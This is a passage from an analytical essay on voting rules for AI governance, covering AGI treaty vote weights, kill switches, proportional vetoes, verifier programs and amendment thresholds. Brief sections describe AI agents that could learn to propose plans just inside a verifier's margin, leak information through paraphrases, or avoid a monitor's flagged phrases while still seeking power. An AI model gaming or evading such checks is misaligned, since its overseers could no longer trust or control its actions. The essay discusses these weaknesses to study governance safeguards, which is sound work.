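If two thirds means two thirds of all equity, a major decision needs 66.7 points out of 100. The founders hold 67, so without outside votes they can lose only a third of a point. The eight smaller founders average 1.9 points each, so all nine founders have to agree unless the dissenter's share is tiny. Under this reading, any equity that companies buy has the same effect as a permanent vote against major decisions.

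If non-voting equity drops out of the total, the US share rises:

| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders' equity, and all 23 points bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' equity, and the 10 points for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
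| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The US has two thirds of the votes whenever the total is 78 points or less, because 52/78 = 2/3. To prevent this, other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 points if countries in good standing can vote, or more than 11 if they can't. Before anyone has bought equity, the US would have two thirds in both cases, so under the draft treaty it could deploy a model or amend the treaty without another country's support.

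The founder requirement would stop the US from deciding votes alone. Suppose only the founders vote. The US can meet the two-thirds test by itself, but it still needs at least five of the other eight founders. This can happen in 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 ways, and the US is decisive in all of them. Each other founder is decisive when the US and exactly four of the remaining seven agree, which can happen in 35 ways. The index is therefore 93/373, or 25%, for the US and 9.4% for each of the others, or 75% for those eight combined. Without the founder requirement, which is missing from the treaty text, the eight would have no voting power despite their equity.

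The original Intelsat's voting formula protected against unilateral US control better than a fixed two-thirds threshold would. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Because the formula required votes on top of the US share, the US could not have made these decisions alone, however large its share became.

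### The argument from feasibility

MacAskill gives the US this much control because it might not join otherwise, and because the most likely alternative is AGI under US control with no formal check from other countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as getting most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. The US would gain money, foreign researchers and a more secure chip supply. Its allies would gain a veto over deployment, which they would not have if the US built AGI alone.

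Two precedents support the claim that the US insists on weighted votes. The Forethought review reports that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not offer them and failed to get the US to join. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the votes, and the US is the only country with enough votes to block them alone.

These cases support some US advantage, but they don't establish that it must be 52%. Intelsat's European members accepted its terms partly because they could not build a rival system. The US now depends on allies for essential parts of the chip supply chain, so those allies could hold out for better terms. In the newsletter version of the proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill also says he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because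 ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

The list of major decisions also omits starting a larger training run, although MacAskill wants the project to be able to slow down at dangerous moments. The draft treaty does require a supermajority to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for further development. The allies' influence over the pace of development would depend on how strict that policy is.

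The main objection is that most of humanity would have no say. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible option. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. India has more than a sixth of the world's people. If it were in good standing but bought no equity, it would receive about 1% of the equity, since half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. That share might not carry a vote.

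Countries in good standing would also get a share of the profits, access to some models and promises to respect their sovereignty. These benefits could be valuable, but determining whether a country is in good standing is itself a major decision for the members. The feasibility argument gives US allies a decent reason to prefer this project to a purely American one, but it gives people in India much less reason to accept the project's decisions as legitimate.

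### Vetoes built into the hardware

An ally's veto has little effect if the US can ignore it and take over the data centres. Forethought's proposal therefore includes kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access, and encrypted model weights that can be decrypted only if two thirds of the founding members agree.

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the encryption. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five give no information about the key. Four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to provide their points, but if someone had copied the weights while they were unlocked, the four could not lock that copy.

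The kill switches could change the balance of power much more. If each leader could use them alone, each of the nine founders would have a veto over running any model, even for ordinary decisions that the US is supposed to make by itself. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips.

### One state can block an amendment

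The draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has a very different amendment rule, under which any one state can block an amendment. Any state can propose an amendment, but at least a third of the states must support considering it, and then every state must accept it. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends the amendment, however, it takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

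Requiring unanimity gives each of the n states equal power, with a Banzhaf index of 1/n, but makes amendments hard to pass. With nine members, only one of the 512 possible combinations of votes passes an amendment. Under the founder requirement in MacAskill's proposal, 93 of the 512 combinations pass one if only the founders vote.

The 90-day rule makes amendments easier to pass because a state that does nothing counts as accepting, though Farzulla would not call that consent. The treaty also lets a majority of the Executive Council change specific definitions and methods of implementation without an amendment. States can keep technical limits up to date by majority vote, but they need unanimity to change the purpose of an article or the voting procedures.

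Giving every state a veto makes the treaty's restrictions hard to weaken, but just as hard to extend. MacAskill's draft makes amendments too easy, since they need only two thirds of the vote share, which the US might hold alone. The later section on changing the rules covers how such rules hold up over time.

### Why unanimity gets harder as members join

If each state independently accepts a proposal with probability 95%, the chance that all n states accept it is 0.95ⁿ. That is 63% for nine states but only 0.6% for a hundred. If approval required only six of the nine states, the chance of approval would be 99.9%.

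Doubts about other members can make this worse. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, consider a member who gets s from vetoing a proposal, perhaps in credit at home for standing firm. If the member stands aside, it gets a larger benefit b if the proposal passes and nothing if someone else vetoes. Suppose it expects each of the other N − 1 members to stand aside with probability p, independently. Standing aside is then worthwhile only if

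b·pᴺ⁻¹ ≥ s, or equivalently p ≥ (s/b)^(1/(N−1)).

| Members | Confidence needed in each other member, if b = 2s | Chance that all accept, if each does so with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 9 | 92% | 63% |
| 29 | 98% | 23% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.6% |

Suppose each member of a group of 29 thinks every other member is as likely to veto a proposal as not, independently of the rest. A member would then choose not to veto only if passing the proposal were worth at least 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as much to them as vetoing it. The independence assumption is pessimistic, because diplomats talk to each other and adjust their proposals.

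Adjusting proposals can weaken them, however. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, the most that can pass is what the least willing member will accept, so a new member can lower that maximum but not raise it if nothing else changes. Suppose three states would accept limits on AI training of strictness up to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They can all agree on 0.7. If a fourth state joins that will accept only 0.3, unanimity reduces the limit to 0.3, while a rule requiring three of the four would keep it at 0.7.

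*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* reaches a related conclusion about risk.

The 2026 paper shows that a group becomes more risk-averse as it grows if its decisions need unanimous approval, and more risk-seeking if any one member's approval is enough. Requiring every state to approve a dangerous experiment would therefore make the project more cautious as members join, but requiring every state to approve a new safety restriction might not, because going without the restriction may be the riskier choice.

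The parties to the Antarctic Treaty have made decisions by consensus for decades. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals submitted to the treaty's meetings since 1991. Members adopted 80% of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they first appeared, compared with 38% of new arrangements. Among proposals with enough follow-up, members had adopted 97% of revisions and 83% of new arrangements after two meetings, so many of the new arrangements were only delayed. Revisions may also pass more easily because they are smaller or part of a scheduled review. Some proposals do not pass even with broad support. In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the parties had still not agreed on it in 2026.

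### What a veto protects and what it costs

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, compared majority rule and unanimity in games where GPT-4.1 represented three groups with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited all three groups. Each game included one plan that would have benefited everyone, but the groups missed it 22 times under unanimity and every time under majority rule.

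Often the problem was that nobody put the good plan to a vote. In one game with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first group controlled the ballot and proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group vetoed this and kept its 42 points, but it could not put the better plan on the ballot.

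In all 60 games of that experiment, the group at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer put such a plan to the vote only six times. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so 31 times. States have more ways to bargain than these models did, but control over what gets voted on matters to them too. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets any state propose an amendment. MacAskill's draft has no rule about who may put a proposal to the vote, so four founders could block a deployment plan but still be unable to get a vote on a safer one.

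## Limits on what a majority may decide

The vetoes in these treaties belong to states. Within a single electorate, a small group can lose every vote even if the organisers count its ballots fairly, so some frameworks limit what the majority may decide.

Suppose 100 people use a messaging service, and 21 of them belong to a religious minority. The other 79 want the service's AI system to read the minority's private messages and report suspicious ones to the police. Under simple majority rule, the proposal passes. Four formal devices would stop it:

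| Device | Rule in this example | What it takes to report all 21 people's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Higher voting threshold | Any change of policy needs 80 votes | 80 of 100 votes |
| Group veto | A change that targets the minority also needs a majority of its members | 51 of 100 votes, including 11 of the minority's 21 |
| Individual right | Each person decides whether the system may report their own messages | The consent of each of the 21 |
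| Constraint | The system never reports private messages | No vote or consent is enough |

The usual supermajorities of two thirds and three quarters would not help, because 79 votes meet both. A threshold of 80 would work, but it would also let any 21 people block any other change. It would protect whatever the status quo is, so if the system were already reporting the messages, the minority would need 80 votes to stop it.

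A group veto is narrower, but someone has to decide who belongs to the minority and which proposals target it. The veto also protects the group more than its members. If 11 of the 21 members agree to the reporting, the other ten lose their privacy. Giving several groups a veto over everything would go too far, because the slightest disagreement between veto holders leads to stalemate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

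An individual right protects even a minority of one, regardless of the status quo. It is hard to define, though, because a message has both a sender and a recipient, and one may consent when the other does not. The constraint avoids the question of whose consent is needed, but it also prevents the system from reporting messages for people who want it to, such as someone receiving death threats.

### Sen's liberal paradox

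Individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible preference profile (universal domain).
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher (the Pareto condition).
3. At least two people are each decisive over some pair of options, meaning that the rule ranks the pair as that person does, whatever anyone else wants (minimal liberalism).

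Suppose the messaging service wants to test its system on one account, and it can use Dora's, Emil's or neither. Dora dislikes the system, but if it has to read someone's messages, she would rather it read hers, because Emil's are full of other people's secrets. Emil would be glad to have the system check his messages for scams, but he thinks Dora needs it more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
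| Dora | Neither | Dora's | Emil's |
| Emil | Dora's | Emil's | Neither |

Dora and Emil each have the right to decide whether the system reads their own account. Dora prefers "neither" to "Dora's", so the rule must rank "neither" above "Dora's". Emil prefers "Emil's" to "neither", so it must rank "Emil's" above "neither". Both prefer "Dora's" to "Emil's", so by the Pareto condition it must rank "Dora's" above "Emil's". These three requirements form a cycle, so whatever the service does, it violates someone's right or overrides a preference they share.

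Mishra points out that Sen's theorem requires that there be a best option, but not transitivity or the independence condition from Arrow's theorem. Rules such as the Borda count, which avoid Arrow's result by giving up independence, therefore do not avoid Sen's.

One way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the preferences people may have. The cycle arises because Dora and Emil each care about the other's account. The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox requires such "nosy" preferences, and Sen himself hoped that people would learn to respect each other's personal choices. But the 79 people who want to read the minority's messages have nosy preferences too, so a designer who assumes that nobody has such preferences ignores the problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this solution is also hard to reconcile with republican theories of freedom, which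 require that nobody be at the mercy of another person's will.

Another option is to give rights priority over unanimous preferences. The service would then test the system on Emil's account, even though both Emil and Dora would rather it used Dora's. This is reasonable if nosy preferences should not count.

People could also trade their rights. Dora could offer to have her account read if Emil keeps his closed, and both would prefer the result. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker definition of rights that allows such deals. But people under pressure may give up rights they need, for example if an employer makes consent a condition of a job.

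*Negative externalities and Sen's liberalism theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2006) suggests that a person should be decisive only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In the messaging case, the 79 would probably say that the minority's private messages endanger them. Someone then has to judge whether that is true, and if the majority is the judge, the right does not protect the minority.

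Robert Nozick and others defined rights as actions people may take, without reference to how society ranks the outcomes. Under this definition, each user would have a switch for their own account. This is closer to how privacy settings work, but it does not remove the inefficiency. Dora would switch the system off for her account and Emil would switch it on for his, although both would prefer it to be on for Dora and off for Emil.

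Anyone who adds rights to a voting rule therefore has to specify what happens when a right conflicts with a unanimous preference. The simplest method is to remove every option that violates a right, then hold a vote on the rest. In the messaging case, this removes every policy that reports people's messages without their consent. The 100 users could still vote on other matters, such as how long the service stores messages that people agree to share.

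Even this method can fail, because rights can conflict. Suppose Emil wants the same setting as Dora, while Dora wants the opposite of Emil's. Under each of the four combinations of settings, one of them wants to flip their own switch, so applying the rights first rules out every option.

The seriousness of the paradox depends on which decisions count as personal. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that Sen's condition is sensible for the colour of someone's wallpaper, but that for state surveillance it would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over parts of the policy. Such power over one's own messages is roughly what a right to privacy means, though it sounds absurd for the surveillance budget. Mishra's use of the theorem is less convincing. In his example, an annotator is decisive over what a chatbot says about a political party, which is not a private matter because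 everyone who asks gets that answer.

### The proportional veto

A group veto does not have to name the group. In 1981 Moulin proposed giving every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. With m options and n voters, a group of t people can block

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 10 options and 100 voters, 20 people can block one option (2 − 1) and 21 people can block two (3 − 1).

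Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) give the exact condition for blocking an option in *Computing the proportional veto core*. A group blocks option c if there is a set of options that every member prefers to c, and the number of options outside this set is no more than the number the group can block. (Their formula has "less than", but their examples require "no more than".) The veto core is the set of options that no group blocks.

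Subtracting one prevents separate groups from together blocking every option. If any 20 people could block two options out of ten, five separate groups of 20 could block all ten. Under Moulin's formula, each group can block slightly less than its proportional share. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, and that no rule based only on group size can let groups block more without sometimes leaving no options.

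In Ianovski and Kondratev's opening example, 60 people rank three options a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. Majority rule picks a. Under the proportional veto, each group can block one option, so the 40 block a, the 60 block c, and b wins. Ianovski and Kondratev say the better choice depends on what is being decided. As president, b would struggle to govern with 60% of the public opposed, but b is a better meeting time, and a is unlikely to work as a settlement of an armed conflict.

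The proportional veto does not help the 21 people in the messaging case if the vote is a simple yes or no, because they can block ⌈0.42⌉ − 1 = 0 of the two options. With ten options they can block two, which is enough if only two of the policies involve reporting their messages. If three do, they cannot block the one they dislike least, and it would take 31 people to block all three. Whoever writes the options can therefore weaken the veto by adding versions of the policy that the minority fears.

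To block an option, the members of a group also have to agree on which options are better than it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that without this requirement, voters could block every option. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. The first can block c and the second can block a. If they could also block b together, because the first prefers a to it and the second prefers c, no option would be left.

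The core often contains several options, so the organisers need another rule to choose among them. When voters rank a few options at random, the core contains about half of the options on average. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, a November 2026 paper, extends the veto to decisions that select several options at once, such as choosing ten principles from a longer list. If a group has enough power to block two options from a set, at least two options in that set must be left off the list.

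Language models can generate an almost unlimited number of options, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) weights each option by how likely a model is to produce it. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the model's output to it. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a group slightly larger than 1% whose members all prefer the neutral summary could block the insult. The Habermas Machine's voting rule ignores duplicates, so the insult would win if a slim majority preferred it to the neutral summaries.

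Chooi and colleagues' algorithm finds a statement that no group can block, up to a tolerance ε. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee depends on the model that drafts the statements. If its developer trained it to propose reporting the minority's messages in 30% of its drafts, 21% of voters could not block all of those drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the model's distribution of drafts broadly acceptable.

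### Deciding what society permits

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules that decide which options society permits, whereas most voting rules choose what to do. For example, a legislature might permit several kinds of AI monitoring and let companies choose among them. Each voter states how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. The rule can permit any number of options, including all or none. Because anyone might later pick any permitted option, each one has to be defensible on its own.

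Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding society's consent from an option.

One reason to prohibit an option is that too few people accept it. A rule based on this reason permits every option that at least a share α of voters approve. Such rules are provably the only ones that treat voters equally, treat equivalent options equally, never penalise an option for gaining an approval, and assess each option independently of the others.

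The second is that it would place a disproportionate burden on a minority. The disapproval veto core adapts Moulin's idea. A group S blocks an option c if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − |S|/n of the options to c, and no member approves c. The approval condition stops people from vetoing an option they find acceptable.

The third reason not to permit an option is that a clearly better one exists. If everyone approves some option, society should not permit one that somebody rejects. To apply this principle more widely, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of c over d if they approve c but not d, or if they approve neither and prefer c. The disapproval Smith set consists of the options that are connected to every other option by a chain of these comparisons, in which each option beats or ties the next.

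None of these rules is enough alone. A majority threshold would permit reporting the minority's messages, since 79% approve. The proportional veto can block every option that most voters approve and leave one that nobody approves. Suppose three voters judge options A, B, C and D. Each ranks a different one of A, B and C last, ranks D just above it, and approves the other two. Each voter can block one option, so together they block A, B and C, although two of the three voters approve each of these, and only D remains.

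Doubling everyone's veto power would guarantee that every permitted option has majority approval, but it would also double the power of tiny groups. Dong and colleagues prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who approve the option. If s(c) people approve c, then a group S of people who disapprove of it blocks it when

|S|/s(c) > 1 − (the share of options that everyone in S prefers to c).

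Options that nobody approves are always excluded. The hardest case for a group of s people out of n is when everyone else approves the option the group wants to exclude, so the group can exclude a share s/(n − s) of the options.

| Size of group, out of 100 | Proportional veto | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 21 | 21% | 27% | 42% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
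| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Small groups can block little more than their proportional share of policies, while half the voters can block anything they all reject. If three of ten policies involve reporting the minority's messages, a minority of 24 people could block all three, whereas the proportional veto would require 31. The 21 people in the example would still be too few.

Applying the disapproval Smith set to the surviving options might protect the minority. If the 79 prefer reporting but would also accept a policy without it, then everyone approves that policy, and society permits only options with unanimous approval. This demanding standard would exclude an option that 99% of people approve because another has 100%, and a single voter could remove an option by pretending to find it unacceptable. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest and leave strategic voting for future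 work.

They tested these rules on five datasets:

- CoVal: 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable.
- Synthetic: 600 artificial elections with 50 voters and five candidates.
- Political: nine surveys about real elections.
- Kidney: 60 elections in which 301 people's priorities determined their votes on 100 imaginary transplant recipients.
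- Moral Machine: 60 elections in which 137 countries "voted" on 100 randomly generated policies for self-driving cars, with preferences estimated from people's answers to dilemmas.

| Dataset | Majority threshold permits an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core permits an option without majority approval | Approval-Weighted Veto Core permits an option that someone rejects although another has unanimous approval |
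|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 50 of 319 | 52 of 319 | 132 of 175 |
| Synthetic | 115 of 600 | 347 of 600 | No unanimous options |
| Political | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | No unanimous options |
| Kidney | 37 of 60 | 60 of 60 | No unanimous options |
| Moral Machine | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never made either of the first two mistakes, and combining it with the disapproval Smith set also removed the third. The theorems guarantee these results, so the failures of the simpler rules are more informative. They suggest that a majority threshold often overrides cohesive minorities, at least for the CoVal and kidney data. However, the combined rule is strict, and in the kidney elections it usually permitted only about one of the 100 candidates.

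The data fall short of real consent. In CoVal, the only dataset about chatbot answers, an answer counts as approved unless the annotator marked it as unacceptable. Farzulla would object that silence is not consent. For the kidney data, people reported how much weight they gave to each feature of a recipient. For the Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues estimated each country's weights from people's earlier choices. In both cases, a formula then turned the weights into votes, so nobody voted on the candidates themselves. It is also unclear what should happen if a rule permits nothing. A chatbot that may not give any of the proposed answers still has to respond, and a refusal counts as a response.

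### Turning a constraint into a check

A constraint that no vote can override needs something to enforce it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes how this could work in a building where AI agents represent the operator, the tenants and the electricity grid. A separate program, the verifier, checks every proposed command before it reaches the equipment.

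The rules have two tiers. The parties can adjust ordinary rules among themselves. For example, the tenants' agent may extend the temperature range of 21 to 26 °C by one degree in return for payment. Entrenched rules protect people outside the negotiation, and changing them takes a more demanding procedure. One of these rules sets an absolute limit of 28 °C in occupied rooms.

In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid asks the building to use less power on a hot afternoon, and the operator's agent proposes to cut the cooling. The verifier predicts the temperature T, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees at 95% confidence. It applies the margin only to the entrenched rule:

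ordinary rule: 21 ≤ T ≤ 27
entrenched rule: T + 1.2 ≤ 28

| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in power use | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Highest predicted temperature | 27.5 °C | 26.7 °C |
| Highest temperature with margin | 28.7 °C | 27.9 °C |
| Result | Refused under both rules | Accepted |

After a refusal, the building stays on its standing schedule. The operator's agent then revises the plan so that the building is cooled in advance, and the verifier accepts it less than a minute after the grid's request. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and Ghoroghi says real margins are commonly larger. With a margin of 2 degrees, the verifier would have refused the revised plan too.

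Such a check relies on a model whose predictions can be wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the prediction, the revised plan would still exceed 28 °C about 2% of the time. Someone could also feed the verifier false sensor readings or send commands to the equipment by another route. Two commands that are safe separately may be unsafe together because they use the same spare capacity. Agents that know the margin can learn to propose plans just inside it. Wrongful refusals are especially hard to detect, because nobody can measure what a command would have done if it never ran. Ghoroghi therefore wants logs, independent audits, appeals heard by people and compensation for mistakes.

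The hardest problem for the messaging case is that no sensor can detect a breach of privacy the way a thermometer measures temperature. A programmer could turn "never report private messages" into a check that blocks any outgoing file containing text from a private message, but the system could still send the police a paraphrase, a risk score or a list of names. A broader check might stop it from sending anything about its users, including a reply to someone who asks for help. Ghoroghi leaves open how to encode rules whose violations sensors cannot detect.

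### A charter for simulated legislators

A weaker approach is to write limits into AI agents' instructions and hope the agents follow them. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tested this in a simulated state with 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played every agent except the mediator, which GPT-4o played. The agents had detailed personalities, with traumas, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters." Over ten legislative sessions, they faced a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage with rumours of corruption.

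The minimal charter gave the agents a few weakly enforced rules. Under the principled charter, legislators and the executive had instructions to ensure minority participation, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. In a third version, the mediator also looked for compromises. All three used first-past-the-post elections.

| Average result | Minimal charter, free debate | Principled charter, free debate | Principled charter, mediated debate |
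|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The Power-Preservation Index measures how often the agents use language about keeping power, weighted by severity. Examples include proposals to ban the minority party from a debate or bypass the legislature. The principled charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again.

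However, a program with fixed rules calculates the index from the agents' speeches, proposals and media reports. Agents whose instructions mention minority participation may avoid the phrases the program looks for. The charter also differs from all four devices because nothing stops a bill that violates it. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran few simulations of each version and that the index can miss subtle manipulation.

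The results are even weaker evidence about human legislatures. The experiment changed the agents' instructions, which language models tend to follow, but human politicians can ignore a charter, especially when their careers are at stake. One model also played nearly all the roles, so the agents probably shared habits that 16 different people would not, as the repeated votes in Li and Hai's study suggest. The experiment is more relevant to groups of AI agents, because developers can put a charter in every agent's instructions, but it would still need to be repeated with other models and with a measure of what the agents do.

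## Rules for changing the rules

A limit on the majority is only as secure as the rule for changing it. Suppose a constitution requires two thirds of the votes to adopt a clause about medical chatbots, but only a simple majority to amend that requirement. A clause with 63% support fails at first. Its supporters can then lower the threshold to 60% and pass the clause at the next meeting, so the two-thirds requirement only delays them.

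Barbera and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe how California changed its voting rule for school bonds. Until 2000, a school bond needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change this requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55%, passed with 53.4% of the vote, too little to pass a school bond under either the old threshold or the new one.

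One remedy is to make the threshold harder to change, but then someone has to choose the rule for amendments. A group that votes on its voting rule needs a rule for that vote, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock raised this problem in *The Calculus of Consent*, but Barbera and Jackson think the book avoids it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

### From axioms to a first rule

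Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, try to stop the regress by having the group agree on axioms before it votes on anything. Each member either approves a proposal or does not, and the first five axioms determine how to count the approvals:

1. Decisiveness: the votes determine whether the group accepts or rejects each proposal.
2. Monotonicity: an accepted proposal stays accepted if more members approve it.
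3. Anonymity: it does not matter which members approve. With the first two axioms, this means that a proposal passes if its share of approvals exceeds some fixed fraction.
4. Concordance: if two proposals are incompatible, so that nobody can approve both, the group cannot accept both. The fraction must therefore be at least one half. At 40%, one camp with 45% of the votes could pass "always diagnose" while another with 45% passed "never diagnose".
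5. Minimality: the group starts with the rule that needs the fewest approvals among those that remain, which is simple majority.

May's theorem derives simple majority rule from the assumption that a voting rule must treat change and the status quo alike. This argument does not make that assumption, so the group can still adopt a supermajority rule later.

To model such a change, Abramowitz and colleagues assume that each member has an ideal threshold. A member approves a new threshold only if it lies between the current one and the ideal, or at the ideal itself. Two more axioms then govern amendments:

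6. Posterior consistency: a change to the threshold must have enough votes under the new threshold as well as the current one.
7. Condorcet consistency: if several thresholds qualify, the group adopts one that no majority would exchange for another of them.

Posterior consistency stops a temporary majority from locking in its preferences. Without it, six members out of ten could vote to require unanimity for everything, and any single member could then block a return to simple majority. Proposition 39 violates the axiom because it passed with 53.4% of the vote but set a threshold of 55%.

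Together, the axioms determine every amendment. With n members and a current threshold of δ, the group raises the threshold to the highest x for which

(number of members whose ideal is at least x) > x·n.

It lowers the threshold to the lowest x for which more than δ·n members have an ideal of at most x. If neither kind of x exists, the threshold stays the same.

Suppose the current threshold is 0.5. Of ten members, three want to keep it at 0.5, two want 0.6, three want 0.7, one wants 0.8 and one wants 0.9.

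| Proposed threshold | Members who want at least this | Votes needed under the new rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 7 | Passes |
| 0.7 | 5 | 8 | Fails |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 | Fails |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | Fails |

The threshold rises to 0.6 and stops there. Going back to 0.5 would take seven votes, and only three members want that. The proposal for 0.7 would fail even without posterior consistency, because five votes out of ten are not a majority. But if one of the members who want 0.6 came to prefer 0.7, six members would support 0.7, enough to pass it under simple majority, and only posterior consistency would prevent the change.

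Abramowitz and colleagues also consider a more conservative version of the seventh axiom, under which the group adopts the qualifying threshold closest to the current one. If the group starts from simple majority and keeps amending until nothing more passes, it ends up with the same threshold.

If the same ten members began with unanimity, however, the member who wants 0.9 would veto every reduction, and unanimity would remain the rule. The group's eventual rule therefore depends on the minimality axiom, which a member who values caution could reasonably reject. Abramowitz and colleagues accept that a group could replace it, for instance with an axiom that makes unanimity the starting rule.

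Members can also lower a high threshold step by step. Suppose a group of ten starts with unanimity, and seven members want a threshold of 0.5 while the other three want 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. All ten approve a reduction to 0.8. Nine then approve 0.7, which is enough at 0.8. Eight approve 0.6, and finally seven approve 0.5. The member who wanted 0.8 voted for the first step and ended up with simple majority, but would have voted against that step if they had foreseen the later ones.

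### Thresholds that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson study which voting rules a group would keep once it had them. In their model, member i supports a typical proposal for change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and prefers the threshold most likely to produce the result they favor. A rule that requires s votes is self-stable if there is no other threshold that s or more members would prefer.

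If everyone has the same pᵢ and n is odd, only simple majority is self-stable. This holds even if each member supports just 1% of proposals, because however a vote splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side.

The result changes when members differ. Suppose a board that approves new uses of AI has four cautious members, who each support 1% of proposals, and six enthusiastic ones, who each support 99%. The cautious members' favourite rule requires eight votes out of ten, and the enthusiasts' favourite requires four. Under simple majority, which requires six votes, the six enthusiasts can lower the threshold to four. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, because neither camp has the votes to change them.

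Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five members favour a threshold of two votes, one favours three and one favours four. When the threshold is two, the last two members have enough votes to raise it to three, and the other three members then have enough votes to lower it again. Such cycles are impossible if the constitution rules out thresholds below a simple majority.

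Many constitutions set a higher threshold for amendments than for ordinary decisions, but this does not guarantee stability either. Suppose a board of 16 decides by simple majority and needs two thirds to change that rule. If five members each support 1% of proposals and the other 11 each support 99%, the 11 have enough votes to lower the ordinary threshold from nine votes to six, the threshold they most prefer. The two-thirds requirement keeps the ordinary threshold stable only if about a third of the members don't want to lower it and about a third don't want to raise it.

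Simple majority is stable for every group if amending it requires unanimity. It gives members the highest total chance of getting their way, so no other threshold can be better for all of them. But requiring unanimity would also protect a rule that turned out to be a mistake.

### Rules that select themselves

*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) sets a stricter test. If a group uses its voting rule to choose among voting rules, and everyone ranks those rules by the outcomes they would produce, the group should end up with the rule it already has.

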